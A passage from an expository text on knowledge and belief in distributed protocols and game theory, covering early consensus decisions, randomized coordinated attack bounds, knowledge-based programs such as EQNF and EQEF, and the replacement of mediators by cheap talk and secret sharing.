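SendWaste decides at most one round later than the protocol of Dwork and Moses. Suppose again that there are ten processes and at most five crashes, and that two processes crash in the first round. One gets its messages to everyone but Ann, and the other to everyone but Bob. Ann and Bob could jointly identify two crashes at time 1, so the waste is 1 and the best possible decision time is 5. In SendWaste, Ann and Bob each miss one message in the first round and estimate the waste as 1 − 1 = 0. In the second round everyone misses two messages and estimates the waste as 2 − 2 = 0, so they decide at time 6.

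Processes may decide later, but each sends only a set of values and one number, whereas messages in the protocol of Dwork and Moses can list up to t processes. The choice of messages matters even more when faulty processes keep running but fail to send or receive some messages. In that model, deciding as early as full information allows requires NP-hard computations, for which nobody knows an efficient method. Alpturer and colleagues leave open whether an efficient protocol can be optimal for a more limited exchange of information.

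### Attacking with a small risk

Even if any number of messages can be lost, the generals can keep the probability of disagreement low by randomising. In the version that George Varghese and Nancy Lynch studied in the 1990s, each process starts with 0 or 1 and must decide on 0 or 1 after R rounds. If any input is 0, everyone must decide 0. If all the inputs are 1 and every message arrives, everyone must decide 1. In all other cases, the processes may disagree with probability at most ε. An adversary chooses the inputs and which messages are lost, but cannot see the random choices.

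In their algorithm, the first process draws a secret number between 1 and R, called the key, and every process sends its whole local state in every round. Each process keeps track of its information level, which is 0 until it has heard from all the others, directly or through another process. From then on, its level is one more than the lowest level it knows the others to have reached. At the end, a process decides 1 if it knows the key, knows that all the inputs are 1, and has a level at least as high as the key.

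The levels do not depend on the key, and Aspnes shows by induction on rounds that the final levels of any two processes differ by at most 1. If the levels are l and l + 1, the processes disagree only if the key is l + 1. The adversary cannot see the key, so this happens with probability 1/R.

For R = 2, the key is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Suppose Ann draws it, and that both inputs are 1, with 1 meaning "attack". Four of the possible patterns of losses are:

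| Messages that arrive | Ann's level | Bob's level | Key is 1 | Key is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 2 | 2 | both attack | both attack |
| all but Ann's second | 2 | 1 | both attack | only Ann attacks |
| only Ann's first | 0 | 1 | only Bob attacks | neither attacks |
| none | 0 | 0 | neither attacks | neither attacks |

In the second and third rows, they disagree for one of the two keys, so the probability is 1/2. If the adversary knew the key, it could always choose the row that makes them disagree.

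Lehnherr and Rajsbaum (2026) prove in *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* that these levels measure nested knowledge. Let φ describe the inputs. A process has level k ≥ 1 exactly when it knows E^(k−1) φ but does not know E^k φ. In the second row of the table, Bob knows both inputs, so he has level 1. Ann knows that they both know the inputs, so she has level 2. The algorithm then becomes a short knowledge-based program in which a general attacks if he knows the key k and knows that E^(k−1)("all inputs are 1") holds. The generals cannot reach common knowledge, so they choose at random how many levels of knowledge to require.

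Varghese and Lynch also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a disagreement probability below 1/(R + 1), which left a small gap between their algorithm and the bound. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed this gap by raising the bound to 1/R.

Their method applies to the table, read from the bottom row to the top. Suppose a two-round algorithm has a probability of disagreement of at most ε. In the bottom row no messages arrive, so Ann cannot rule out that Bob's input is 0, and she must never attack. She has the same local state in the third row, so she does not attack there either, and Bob attacks with probability at most ε. Bob has the same local state in the second row, so his probability there is also at most ε, and Ann's is at most 2ε. Ann has the same local state in the top row, where every message arrives and she must attack for certain, so 2ε ≥ 1 and ε ≥ 1/2. With R rounds, the probability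 of attacking must rise from 0 to 1 in R steps of at most ε, so ε ≥ 1/R.

The earlier proof, as Aspnes presents it, lets a process at level 0 attack with probability up to ε, which adds one step and gives the bound 1/(R + 1). But a process at level 0 has not heard from another process whose input might be 0, so its probability of attacking must be exactly 0.

Reducing the risk to 1% takes 100 rounds. Two messages were enough in the example from Zamir and Moses, where the channel lost each message independently with probability 0.1. The bound of 1/R applies to a worst-case adversary, who can block any set of messages.

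Lehnherr and Rajsbaum show that the lower bound falls to c·3^(−R), for some constant c, if the adversary has to let at least one message through in each round. With two processes, the 3^R possible runs form a line. Each end is a run in which one process hears nothing, and the middle is the run in which every message arrives. The probability of attacking can therefore rise from 0 to 1 over a number of steps that grows exponentially with R, so each step can be far smaller than 1/R.

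## Equilibrium as a program that tests beliefs

In Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's program, a general attacks if he knows enough about what the others know. A program like this, which tests what a player knows or believes, is called knowledge-based. An ordinary program tests only what the player can read from its local state.

Halpern and Moses wrote a knowledge-based program in which each player of a game plays her intended strategy if she believes that no other strategy would give her a higher payoff. Depending on the players' prior beliefs, the program yields Nash equilibrium or one of two more permissive solution concepts (definitions of reasonable play).

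### Why the program alone does not determine behaviour

Halpern and Moses introduce knowledge-based programs with a simple example for a player i:

> if not B_i(Ann has the information), then send Ann a message

Suppose Bob runs this program in every round, and so far he has sent Ann one message and heard nothing. If the channel delivers every message in the round he sends it, he believes that Ann has the information, so he sends nothing. If the channel can lose messages, he does not believe this, so he sends another message. Bob's local state is the same in both cases, but his beliefs also depend on the runs in the system and their probabilities.

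The runs in turn depend on what Bob does, which depends on the test. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) describes this mutual dependency as central to the meaning of such programs.

To avoid this circularity, we guess an ordinary protocol P and check it. We generate the system of P's runs in the given context, evaluate the program's tests in that system, and compare the actions the program then prescribes with P's actions. If they agree, P implements the program. In their work on games, Halpern and Moses require agreement only in local states that occur with positive probability.

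If the channel never loses a message, Bob can implement his program by sending one message and stopping. Repeating the message until Ann acknowledges it does not implement the program, because Bob already believes after one round that she has the information. If the channel loses each message with some fixed probability, Bob implements the program by repeating the message until an acknowledgement arrives, and stopping after one message no longer works.

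### No implementation, one or several

A program can have more than one implementation in the same context. Fagin and colleagues imagine a player whose local state is a single bit, initially 0, and who follows the rule "set the bit to 1 if you know that it will be 1 at some time". If she sets it at once, she knows that it will be 1, so she has followed the rule. If she never sets it, it will never be 1, so she cannot know that it will be, and she has again followed the rule.

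The rule "set the bit to 1 if you know that it will never be 1" has no implementation. If the player never sets the bit, she knows that she never will, so she should set it. If she sets it, she did not know that it would never be 1, so she should not have set it.

Both rules refer to the future, but Fagin and colleagues also describe a program that refers only to the present and has two implementations. A robot starts at position 0 on a track. At each step, the environment moves it forward one position or leaves it in place. The robot's sensor is off by at most 1, its local state is the current reading, and its only decision is when to halt. Its program is "halt if you know that your position is 2, 3 or 4".

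In one implementation, the robot halts only when it reads 3. It may then pass through all three positions without ever reading 3, so it could be at position 5 when it reads 4. Because the robot doesn't know where it is, the program does not prescribe halting.

In the other implementation, the robot halts when it reads 3, 4 or 5. It never gets past position 4, because every possible reading there is one of these. A reading of 5 therefore means that it is at 4, and a reading of 4 means that it is at 3 or 4. The robot knows enough to halt because its halting rule keeps it from going past 4. Only this implementation guarantees that the robot stops in the right place.

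Adding a clock to the robot's local state removes the ambiguity. At time 3 the robot can be no further than position 3, so if it reads 4 at that time, it knows that it is at 3 and has to halt. With the clock, halting on readings of 3, 4 or 5 implements the program, and halting only on a reading of 3 does not.

Fagin and colleagues prove more generally that exactly one system represents a program if the program's tests do not refer to the future, all players can always tell the time, and the context does not exclude any partial run that the players could produce. The proof builds the system round by round. The runs up to time m determine the result of every test at time m, and these results determine what the players do in round m + 1.

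*Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013) presents a tool that automatically finds the implementation in settings of this kind. In other settings, implementations can be hard to find, and Huang and van der Meyden use their strategy logic to reason about all of a program's possible implementations at once.

### The program EQNF

Halpern and Moses's program is for games in normal form, in which each player chooses a strategy once and all choose at the same time. They call it EQNF, and player i's version is, with the formula partly in words:

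```
for each strategy S:
    if B_i( i is about to play S, and
            for every number x, if EU_i = x, then
            for every strategy S′,
                if i were to play S′, EU_i would be at most x )
    then play S
```

EU_i is the payoff that i expects, given her beliefs about the others.

The first line loops over her deterministic strategies, and the program tests each one separately. A player with a mixed strategy has already randomised by this point, and her local state contains the strategy she drew.

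The test then requires her to believe that she is about to play S. She can believe this of only one strategy, so at most one test succeeds. The program therefore checks a strategy that she has already chosen rather than searching for a good one. In the journal version, Halpern and Moses describe the players as having "a last-minute chance to change their minds".

The number x is the utility she expects from playing S. We need it because EU_i may have a different value if she plays something else. The remaining condition requires that the utility she would expect from each alternative S′ be at most x, so she keeps to S if an alternative is equally good.

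In the game from the first section, Alice picks Top or Bottom, Bob picks Left or Right, and the payoffs, Alice's first, are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Bottom | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose it is certain that Alice will play Bottom and Bob will play Left. Neither would gain by switching, so Alice's test for Bottom and Bob's test for Left succeed, and they play those strategies.

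Now suppose it is certain that they will play Top and Left. Alice's test for Top fails because she expects 3 and Bottom would give her 4. Her test for Bottom also fails, because she is not about to play it. In the journal version, a player does nothing if no test succeeds. Alice plays Top in this system, so her behaviour does not match the program.

### "If I were to play something else"

The comparison with S′ needs a different "if" from the one in ordinary logic, where "A implies B" is true whenever A is false. If Alice is about to play Top, then "Alice plays Bottom" is false, so "if Alice plays Bottom, she gets at most 3" is true, even though Bottom would give her 4. With the ordinary "if", any strategy a player intended would pass its test, so every profile would satisfy the program.

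Halpern and Moses therefore use a counterfactual, in the sense that goes back to the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true if, among the situations where A is true, B holds in those most similar to the actual one. In a normal-form game, if A is "Alice plays Bottom", the most similar run is the one in which she plays Bottom and Bob plays what he actually plays.

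Distributed protocols raise the same problem, as Halpern and Moses show with the bit-transmission problem in *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming*. Suppose every message takes exactly five rounds to arrive. A sender that repeats the bit until it gets an acknowledgement sends it ten times, while one that stops when it knows that the receiver has the bit sends it five times. Since delivery is certain, sending it once would be enough, so it seems better for the sender to stop when it knows that the receiver will eventually get the bit.

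But no protocol implements that program. If the sender is going to send the bit, it knows that the receiver will get the bit, so it should not send it. If the sender is never going to send the bit, the receiver will not get it, so the sender should send it. A draft of *Reasoning About Knowledge* contained this program for several months before the problem was noticed.

Replacing the test with the ordinary implication "if I do nothing now, the receiver will eventually get the bit" does not help, because the implication is true whenever the sender is about to send. The counterfactual version works. Before the sender has sent anything, the receiver would not get the bit if the sender did nothing, so the sender sends it. After that, the receiver would get the bit anyway, so the sender stops after one message.

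If it is certain that Alice and Bob will play Bottom and Left, the system their protocol generates contains just one run. To answer the counterfactual question of what Alice would get from Top, we also need the run with Top and Left. Halpern and Moses therefore evaluate the program in a complete system, which contains every run that some protocol could generate in the context. This game has four such runs, one for each combination of strategies.

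As with Ann and Bob's ten runs, the extra runs have probability 0, so Alice believes that Bob will play Left but does not know it. The program therefore tests beliefs. In the bit-transmission problem, Halpern and Moses get the same effect without probabilities. They give rank 0 to the runs of the protocol and higher ranks to all others, and a player believes whatever is true in the lowest-ranked runs compatible with its local state. They prove that, for statements without counterfactuals, players in runs of the protocol believe in the larger system exactly what they know in the smaller one.

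Following a reviewer's suggestion, the journal version simplifies the program by leaving the counterfactual out of the formula. Alice plays a if she intends to and if EU(a) is at least EU(a′) for every alternative a′. To calculate EU(a′), we keep the beliefs about Bob that she has when she intends a, and change only her action. She always knows her own intention and probabilities, so the test can use K_i instead of B_i. The same program also covers games with several moves, and with a different kind of prior it covers sequential equilibrium.

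### Three theorems about priors

We fix a single protocol, "play the strategy that your local state contains". Whether it implements EQNF depends on the prior, which gives the probability of each combination of strategies.

A profile of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if the protocol implements EQNF under a common prior in which the players choose their strategies independently, with the probabilities in the profile.

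Aumann introduced correlated equilibrium in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known distribution and tells each player only her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. Halpern and Moses prove that a distribution is a correlated equilibrium if and only if the protocol implements EQNF with that distribution as the common prior. The strategies no longer have to be independent.

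A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some beliefs about the others' strategies, where each strategy that those beliefs allow is itself a best response to some beliefs, and so on. The players can have different priors.

To prove the theorem on Nash equilibrium, suppose first that the profile is an equilibrium and that player i's local state contains a strategy T that she draws with positive probability. Because the players draw their strategies independently, she learns nothing about the others' draws from her own, so she expects them to play their equilibrium strategies. T must be a best response to these, since otherwise she would gain by shifting probability from T to a better strategy. So her test for T succeeds, and the program prescribes T, as the protocol does.

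Conversely, suppose the protocol implements EQNF under a common prior with independent strategies. Then every strategy that player i plays with positive probability passes its test, so it is a best response to the others' mixed strategies. Any mixture of best responses is also a best response, so no player gains by deviating, and the profile is a Nash equilibrium.

For correlated equilibrium, the argument is the same except that what player i believes about the others may depend on which strategy she drew.

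### What Alice believes after a recommendation

Besides (Bottom, Left) and (Top, Right), the game has an equilibrium in which both players toss a fair coin to choose their moves. If Bob plays Left with probability q, Alice expects 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from Top and 4q from Bottom. These are equal when q = 1/2, and she then expects 2 from either move. The game is symmetric, so the same holds for Bob. The conference version calls this mixed equilibrium the best Nash equilibrium of the game, but its expected payoffs add up to 4, while the payoffs in each of the other two add up to 5. The journal version lists all three equilibria.

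A mediator can do better by drawing Top and Left, Top and Right, or Bottom and Left, each with probability 1/3. Alice then gets (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 8/3 on average, and so does Bob. We can check that she has no reason to disobey:

- If the mediator recommends Top, Alice considers it equally likely that Bob's recommendation is Left or Right. Top gives her (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and Bottom gives her (4 + 0)/2 = 2, so her test for Top succeeds.
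- If the mediator recommends Bottom, Alice is certain that Bob's recommendation is Left. Bottom gives her 4, and Top would give her 3.

Her local state has to include the recommendation. Without it, she would think Bob plays Left with probability 2/3. Her expected payoff would then be 7/3 from Top and 8/3 from Bottom, so she would never play Top. Halpern and Moses note that in the Nash case it makes no difference whether the local state includes the player's strategy, because her beliefs about the others are the same whichever strategy she draws.

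The mediator cannot recommend (Top, Left) with probability above 1/3. Alice obeys a recommendation to play Top only if (Top, Right) is at least as likely as (Top, Left). By symmetry, Bob obeys a recommendation to play Left only if (Bottom, Left) is at least as likely as (Top, Left). Since (Top, Left) has the highest total payoff, the expected payoffs add up to at most 16/3, which the mediator achieves.

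The following table gives five common priors under which the protocol implements EQNF. They differ only in the probabilities of the four runs.

| Source of the prior | Top, Left | Top, Right | Bottom, Left | Bottom, Right | Payoff to each | Type of equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect Bottom and Left | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Alice 4, Bob 1 | Nash |
| Both expect Top and Right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Alice 1, Bob 4 | Nash |
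| Separate coin tosses | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2 | Nash |
| One coin toss that both see | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5/2 | correlated |
| Mediator | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 8/3 | correlated |

Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, since the theorem for correlated equilibrium has one requirement fewer.

### Different priors

All four strategies in this game are rationalizable. Top is a best response if Alice expects Right, and Right is a best response if Bob expects Top. Bottom is a best response if Alice expects Left, and Left is a best response if Bob expects Bottom.

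The theorem in the journal version assigns each player j a set Z_j of strategies and a prior. Player j's prior must give positive probability to every strategy in Z_j, and probability 0 to any combination that includes a strategy outside the players' sets. A strategy for player i is rationalizable if and only if there are such sets and priors such that the strategy is in Z_i and players with these priors follow the program.

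For this game, the sets can contain all the strategies. Alice's prior might give probability 0.9 to (Top, Right) and 0.1 to (Bottom, Left), and Bob's might give them 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. Any other positive probabilities for these two combinations would also work, because each player becomes certain of the other's strategy once they know their own.

The conference version did not require the positive probabilities, and without them some strategies that are not rationalizable satisfy the theorem's condition. Suppose one strategy gives Alice a payoff of 0 whatever Bob does, and another always gives her 1. The first is never a best response. But if Alice's prior gives probability 0 to the local state in which she intends to play it, the implementation condition does not apply there, and the strategy counts as rationalizable.

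Rationalizability does not require anyone's beliefs to be correct. Alice may play Bottom because she expects Left, while Bob plays Right because he expects Top. Each action is a best response to that player's belief, and both players get 0.

### How much the program explains

The players follow the same program in all three theorems, so the differences between the solution concepts come from whether the players have a common prior and whether their strategies are independent under it.

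Game theorists already knew much of this in another form. *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (Halpern and Moses, 2016) presents 1987 results by Aumann and by Brandenburger and Dekel that use the same conditions on priors. These results assume common knowledge of rationality instead of using a program, meaning that every player plays a best response to her beliefs at every state of the model. The program includes the same assumption, because the definition of implementation makes it common knowledge that everyone is following the program.

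Under both forms, some system with these properties exists for every equilibrium. Neither form implies that players who reach an equilibrium reasoned this way. As Halpern and Moses point out, Aumann and Brandenburger showed in 1995 that players can play a Nash equilibrium without common knowledge of rationality.

The program also does not find equilibria. To run it, Alice needs beliefs about Bob's strategy, and in equilibrium those beliefs have to match what he does, which depends on his beliefs about her. We found the mixed equilibrium by solving 1 + 2q = 4q, and then checked that it satisfies the program. Halpern and Moses acknowledge that they give no procedure for calculating what the players need to know. They add that the conditions under which a knowledge-based program has a unique implementation do not carry over to systems with probabilities, because those conditions do not show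 how to compute the probabilities.

They also concede that the framework involves a lot of overhead, which may not be worth it if these theorems are the only benefit. But they argue that the program is easy to adapt. If players have private information, such as Ann's bit v, we add it to their local states. If players follow a rule other than maximising expected payoff, we reinterpret EU. For example, a player might choose the strategy that minimises her greatest possible regret, which is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got.

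The theorems also don't determine which prior is right for a given situation. A common prior is reasonable if there is a mediator and both players know how the mediator draws the recommendations. Without a mediator, it is harder to justify. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* argues that even if there are good reasons to assume that the players all know the model, these do not justify assuming that they ever had prior beliefs about its states, let alone the same ones. If Alice and Bob have never played before and nobody advises them, the program is compatible with all four outcomes of their game.

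## What players believe after a deviation

Halpern and Moses's program for normal-form games, EQNF, tests a player's beliefs only in local states that occur with positive probability. But whether a protocol is an equilibrium also depends on local states that arise only if somebody deviates, because a player considering a deviation has to ask what the others would do in those states.

The definitions of knowledge and belief don't settle what a player believes at a local state that arises only after a deviation. If the system contains only the runs of the protocol, no point in it has that local state, so K_i φ holds vacuously for every φ. If the analyst adds the runs with deviations and gives them probability 0, the player knows what the rules of the game imply, but evaluating B_i would require conditioning on an event of probability 0.

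### An empty threat

Halpern and Moses illustrate the problem with a game of two moves. Ann can go down, which ends the game, or across, which gives Bob the move. He can then go down or across. Suppose the payoffs, Ann's first, are:

| Ann goes down | Ann goes across, Bob down | Ann goes across, Bob across |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Ann goes down, and Bob plans to go across if he gets the move. This is a Nash equilibrium, because Ann gets 1 and would get 0 by going across, and Bob gets 3 whatever he plans. But Ann is giving in to a threat that Bob would not carry out. If she did go across, he would get 1 by going down and 0 by going across, so he would go down.

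The profile generates a single run, and Bob never moves in it. A program that tests only the local states in that run therefore never tests his plan.

### Belief systems and consistency

Bob needs no beliefs to see that going down is better, because his information set contains only one node. With messages, an information set usually contains several. Suppose Ann can offer Bob an object for 10, and making the offer costs her 1. The object is worth 30 to Bob if v = 1 and nothing if v = 0, and the two values are equally likely. Suppose also that Ann never makes an offer and Bob plans to refuse any offer. Neither gains by deviating alone, so this is again a Nash equilibrium. If Bob receives an offer and assigns probability p to v = 1, buying is worth 30p − 10 to him, so he should refuse only if p is at most 1/3.

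Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, makes these beliefs part of the equilibrium. It is a pair (σ, b) of a strategy profile and a belief system. The belief system b assigns to each information set I a probability distribution b_I over the nodes in I. The pair must meet two conditions:

- Sequential rationality: at every information set I of every player i, no other strategy for i gives a higher expected payoff from I onwards, if b_I gives the probability of each node in I and the others follow σ.
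- Consistency: there is a sequence of profiles σ¹, σ², ... that converges to σ, in which every action at every information set has positive probability, and for every node h in every information set I, b_I(h) is the limit of Pr(h)/Pr(I) under these profiles.

A completely mixed profile gives every action positive probability, so play can reach every information set and Bayes' rule gives the probabilities of the nodes in each set. We can think of each σᵐ as the protocol with a small probability of mistakes, which shrinks as m grows.

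Suppose Ann does not know v. Her local state is then the same for both values, so she makes an offer by mistake equally often in either case. Bob assigns probability 1/2 to v = 1 under every σᵐ, and therefore also in the limit. Buying gives him 5 on average, so refusing is not sequentially rational.

If Ann does know v, her mistakes can depend on it. Suppose she makes an offer by mistake with probability 1/m when v = 0 and 1/m² when v = 1. When Bob receives an offer, his probability for v = 1 is (1/m²)/(1/m + 1/m²) = 1/(m + 1), which converges to 0 as m grows. He refuses, Ann stays silent, and the pair is a sequential equilibrium. If we swap the two probabilities, Bob becomes certain in the limit that v = 1 and buys, so the profile fails under those mistakes. The original pair is still a sequential equilibrium because the definition requires only that some sequence of mistakes works. Halpern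 and Moses note that the choice of mistakes hardly affects beliefs at points that normal play reaches but completely determines them everywhere else.

Without consistency, Bob could be certain that v = 0 even when Ann does not know v. Weak sequential equilibrium allows this because it requires Bayesian updating only at information sets that play reaches, as *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) explains. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a version that also drops the requirement of best responses at information sets that play does not reach, which would again allow Bob's threat in the two-move game.

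Kreps and Wilson's definition does not provide a method for finding a suitable sequence. *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium* (2025) gives an equivalent definition that leads to a system of polynomial conditions, and uses it to find all the sequential equilibria of small games.

### The program EQEF

For games with several moves, Halpern and Moses change EQNF so that the player tests moves instead of whole strategies. In player i's version of the program, EQEF, the formula is again partly in words:

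```
for each move a that i can make now:
    if B_i( i is about to play a, and
            for every number x, if EU_i = x, then
            for every move a′ that i can make now,
                if i were to play a′, EU_i would be at most x )
    then play a
```

We evaluate "if i were to play a′" by considering the run in which i plays a′ now and everyone, including i, otherwise follows the same strategies as before.

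To make B_i meaningful everywhere, Halpern and Moses use a prior with infinitesimal probabilities. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than every positive real number, in a number system that extends the reals. Every finite number in this system has a standard part, which is the closest real number. A single prior with infinitesimal mistakes replaces the sequence σ¹, σ², .... In the example where Ann knows v, she makes an offer with probability ε when v = 0 and ε² when v = 1. After an offer, Bob assigns probability ε/(1 + ε) to v = 1, which is infinitesimal, so its standard part is 0.

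Their theorem concerns games with perfect recall and standard contexts, where local states match information sets. A profile is a sequential equilibrium for some belief system if and only if there is a common prior over the players' strategies such that:

- every combination of strategies has positive, though possibly infinitesimal, probability;
- the players' strategies are independent;
- the standard part of the prior gives the probabilities in the profile;
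- the protocol "make the move that your strategy prescribes" implements EQEF, if we read EU_i = x as "the standard part of i's expected payoff is x".

In the two-move game, the prior assigns at least an infinitesimal probability to Ann going across, so Bob can condition on that move. He then expects 1 from going down and 0 from going across, so the program requires him to go down, and his threat fails the test.

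This depends on what "implements" means. Under the conference paper's definition, the protocol must agree with the program only in runs whose probability has a positive standard part. Read literally, this definition exempts Bob's threat, because he moves only in runs of infinitesimal probability. Halpern and Moses avoid the problem in their 2016 paper by testing a player's strategy at every information set and exempting only moves that the player herself makes with infinitesimal probability.

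Because EU_i is read as a standard part, players may ignore infinitesimal losses. Suppose Ann gets 2 if she goes down, 2 if she goes across and Bob goes down, and 0 if both go across. If Bob goes across by mistake with infinitesimal probability ε, Ann expects 2 − 2ε from going across. The loss of 2ε is infinitesimal, so sequential equilibrium allows either move. Reinhard Selten's perfect equilibrium, from 1975, requires a best response that takes the mistakes into account, so Ann must go down. Perfect equilibrium requires common knowledge that every move is exactly optimal, while sequential equilibrium requires common knowledge only that every move is optimal up to an infinitesimal.

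The program checks one change of move at a time, but a player could change several. Halpern and Moses show that checking single changes is enough for sequential equilibrium in a finite game with perfect recall. They work backwards from the player's last information sets. If no single change gains more than an infinitesimal, a plan that changes moves at d successive information sets gains at most d times an infinitesimal, which is still infinitesimal.

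For games without perfect recall, Halpern and Pass distinguish two notions of sequential equilibrium. In the ex ante notion, the player commits to a strategy before the game; in the interim notion, she may reconsider at each information set. In the forgetting game, the strategy f satisfies the ex ante notion but not the interim one, because at x1 she would rather switch. Halpern and Pass also define the belief b_I(h) as the probability that play passes through h, given that it reaches I, so the beliefs at an information set can add up to more than 1. For example, an absentminded driver who exits with probability 1/3 assigns probability 1 to the first exit and 2/3 to the second.

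### Conversation instead of a mediator

Sequential equilibrium is demanding when players talk to each other, because almost any message could arrive unexpectedly. A good test is whether Alice and Bob could get the same result just by talking, without the mediator who recommended one of three combinations with equal probability.

Economists call such conversation cheap talk, because messages don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Two players cannot replace the mediator with cheap talk. Wang (2025), in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator*, credits Elchanan Ben-Porath with the result that cheap talk between two players yields only mixtures of Nash equilibria. Both players hear the whole conversation, and given what they have heard, their remaining private coin tosses are independent, so their moves must form a Nash equilibrium. Alice and Bob's payoffs therefore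 add up to at most 5, compared with 16/3 with the mediator.

With more players, some of them can talk in private. Suppose Carol and Dan join the game, and their payoffs do not depend on what anybody does. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (Geffner and Halpern, 2023) gives a general method that works for these four players, as long as the mediator's probabilities are rational numbers. Its main tool is secret sharing, which splits a number among the players so that none of them can learn it alone.

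Suppose Carol wants to share the secret number 5 among four players. She picks a random slope, say 3, and gives player j the value 5 + 3j modulo 11, so the shares are 8, 0, 3 and 6. Any single share fits every possible secret, each with a different slope, so it reveals nothing about the secret, but two shares determine the line and hence the secret. If one player reports a false share, the other three shares still lie on Carol's line, while any other line passes through at most two of the four reported points. With only three players, one false share would leave three equally plausible lines, one through each pair of points.

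In general, the shares lie on a random polynomial of degree k, so k players together learn nothing and k + 1 can recover the secret. Players can also compute with shared numbers without revealing them. The protocol has four phases:

1. Each player picks a random number between 1 and N and shares it, along with any private information that the mediator would have asked for.
2. The players add the random numbers modulo N, still in shared form, and compute shares of the move that the mediator would have recommended to each player.
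3. Each player sends every other player the shares of that player's recommendation.
4. Each player reconstructs her own recommendation and follows it.

For Alice and Bob, N = 3, with one number for each of the mediator's combinations. The sum is uniformly distributed as long as at least one player chooses at random. As with the mediator, Alice learns her own recommendation and nothing about Bob's beyond what hers implies.

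### Lies and impossible messages

If at most one of the four players deviates, the others can still finish the protocol, so it is a Nash equilibrium. But suppose Dan follows the protocol and receives contradictory messages, so he knows that somebody else has deviated. If he deviates too, there are two deviators, and the protocol guarantees nothing.

Geffner and Halpern show that players' beliefs after a deviation can affect whether a protocol is a sequential equilibrium. In a four-player version of their example, each player chooses a number from 1 to 4. Everyone gets 0 if the players choose at least three different numbers, and 1 otherwise. A mediator recommends four different numbers in random order. No single player can change the payoff of 0, so obeying is an equilibrium. But if strange messages make Dan think that Alice and Bob may both be about to play 2, he should play 2 as well, so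 the protocol is not a sequential equilibrium under his beliefs.

To find better beliefs, they define a lie relative to the protocol. A message from player i to player j is a lie if the protocol does not allow it, given i's local history. That history includes i's coin tosses, so the protocol always allows exactly one message. A lie in this sense need not be false. If Ann's protocol requires silence when v = 0, then sending the true message "v = 0" is a lie. In a synchronous system, silence is also a lie if the protocol requires a message. The receiver may not recognise a lie, because the protocol may require the same message when the sender has a different input.

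A belief system is k-paranoid if every group of at most k players believes, in every local state, that the other players have never lied to each other. The beliefs must also come from a sequence of completely mixed profiles in which lies do not depend on the liar's local history. Dan then believes that only he has received lies, and that those lies are random. If he thought Alice would send him a particular impossible message only when she held a particular recommendation, he would learn her recommendation from the message and might act on it.

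It is hard to show that such beliefs are consistent. Suppose every message is a lie with the same probability 1/m, and Dan receives three strange messages in round 3, one from each of the others. A single lie from Alice to Bob in round 1 could explain all three, because it may have changed what Bob told Alice and Carol in round 2. One lie has probability of order 1/m and three lies have probability of order 1/m³, so Dan would conclude that Bob has been misled.

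Geffner and Halpern therefore make early lies much rarer than late ones. With four players, a lie in round r has probability m^(−1/8^r), so one lie in round 1 has probability m^(−1/8) = m^(−7/56). The probability that all three other players lie to Dan in every later round is at least m^(−3/56), because 3(1/64 + 1/512 + ...) = 3/56. As m grows, the ratio of the probability of the late lies to that of the early lie goes to infinity.

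For any history in which two other players lied to each other, we can construct another in which Dan has the same local state by correcting the first such lie and letting the others send Dan the same messages as before, which may now be lies. The new history is infinitely more likely in the limit, so Dan assigns probability 0 to the original. He believes that the others will complete the protocol whatever he does, so he has no reason to deviate from it. In the number game, he expects the other three to play different numbers, and his own choice then makes no difference.

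Consistency permits these beliefs but gives no reason to hold them. A player who thinks mistakes are equally likely in every round would reason differently from Dan, and might profit by deviating. The result shows that the players can have beliefs that support the protocol, which is all sequential equilibrium requires.

### How many players it takes

The construction also covers coalitions whose members pool their information, as in the definition of distributed knowledge. A sequential equilibrium is k-resilient if no coalition of at most k players can make all its members better off by deviating at any of its information sets. Geffner and Halpern prove that n players can replace the mediator in every k-resilient sequential equilibrium if n > 3k in a synchronous system, and if n > 4k in an asynchronous one. For k = 1, four players are enough in a synchronous system and five in an asynchronous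 one. Dino Gerardi had shown in 2004 that five were enough in the synchronous case.

The asynchronous bound is higher because a player cannot tell a missing message from a late one. When a player shares a secret, the players can wait for only n − k confirmations, since k players may never reply. Up to k of those who confirm may be deviators, so as few as n − 2k honest players may hold shares. Reconstruction needs 2k + 1 consistent shares, so n must be at least 4k + 1.

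Both bounds are tight, in the sense that with fewer players some mediator equilibrium has no replacement. Geffner and Halpern (2021), in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*, prove this for the asynchronous case. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, cover the synchronous case and also allow t players with unknown payoffs, who may simply be malicious. With fewer than 3k + 3t + 1 players, replacing the mediator requires further assumptions. Their results for Nash equilibrium in synchronous systems are:

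| Condition | What else the players need | Smallest n for k = 1, t = 0 | Smallest n for k = 1, t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3k + 3t | nothing | 4 | 7 |
| n > 2k + 3t | a punishment strategy and known payoffs | 3 | 6 |
| n > 2k + 2t | broadcast; result approximate | 3 | 5 |
| n > k + 3t | cryptography; result approximate | 2 | 5 |
| n > k + t | cryptography and a public-key infrastructure; result approximate | 2 | 3 |

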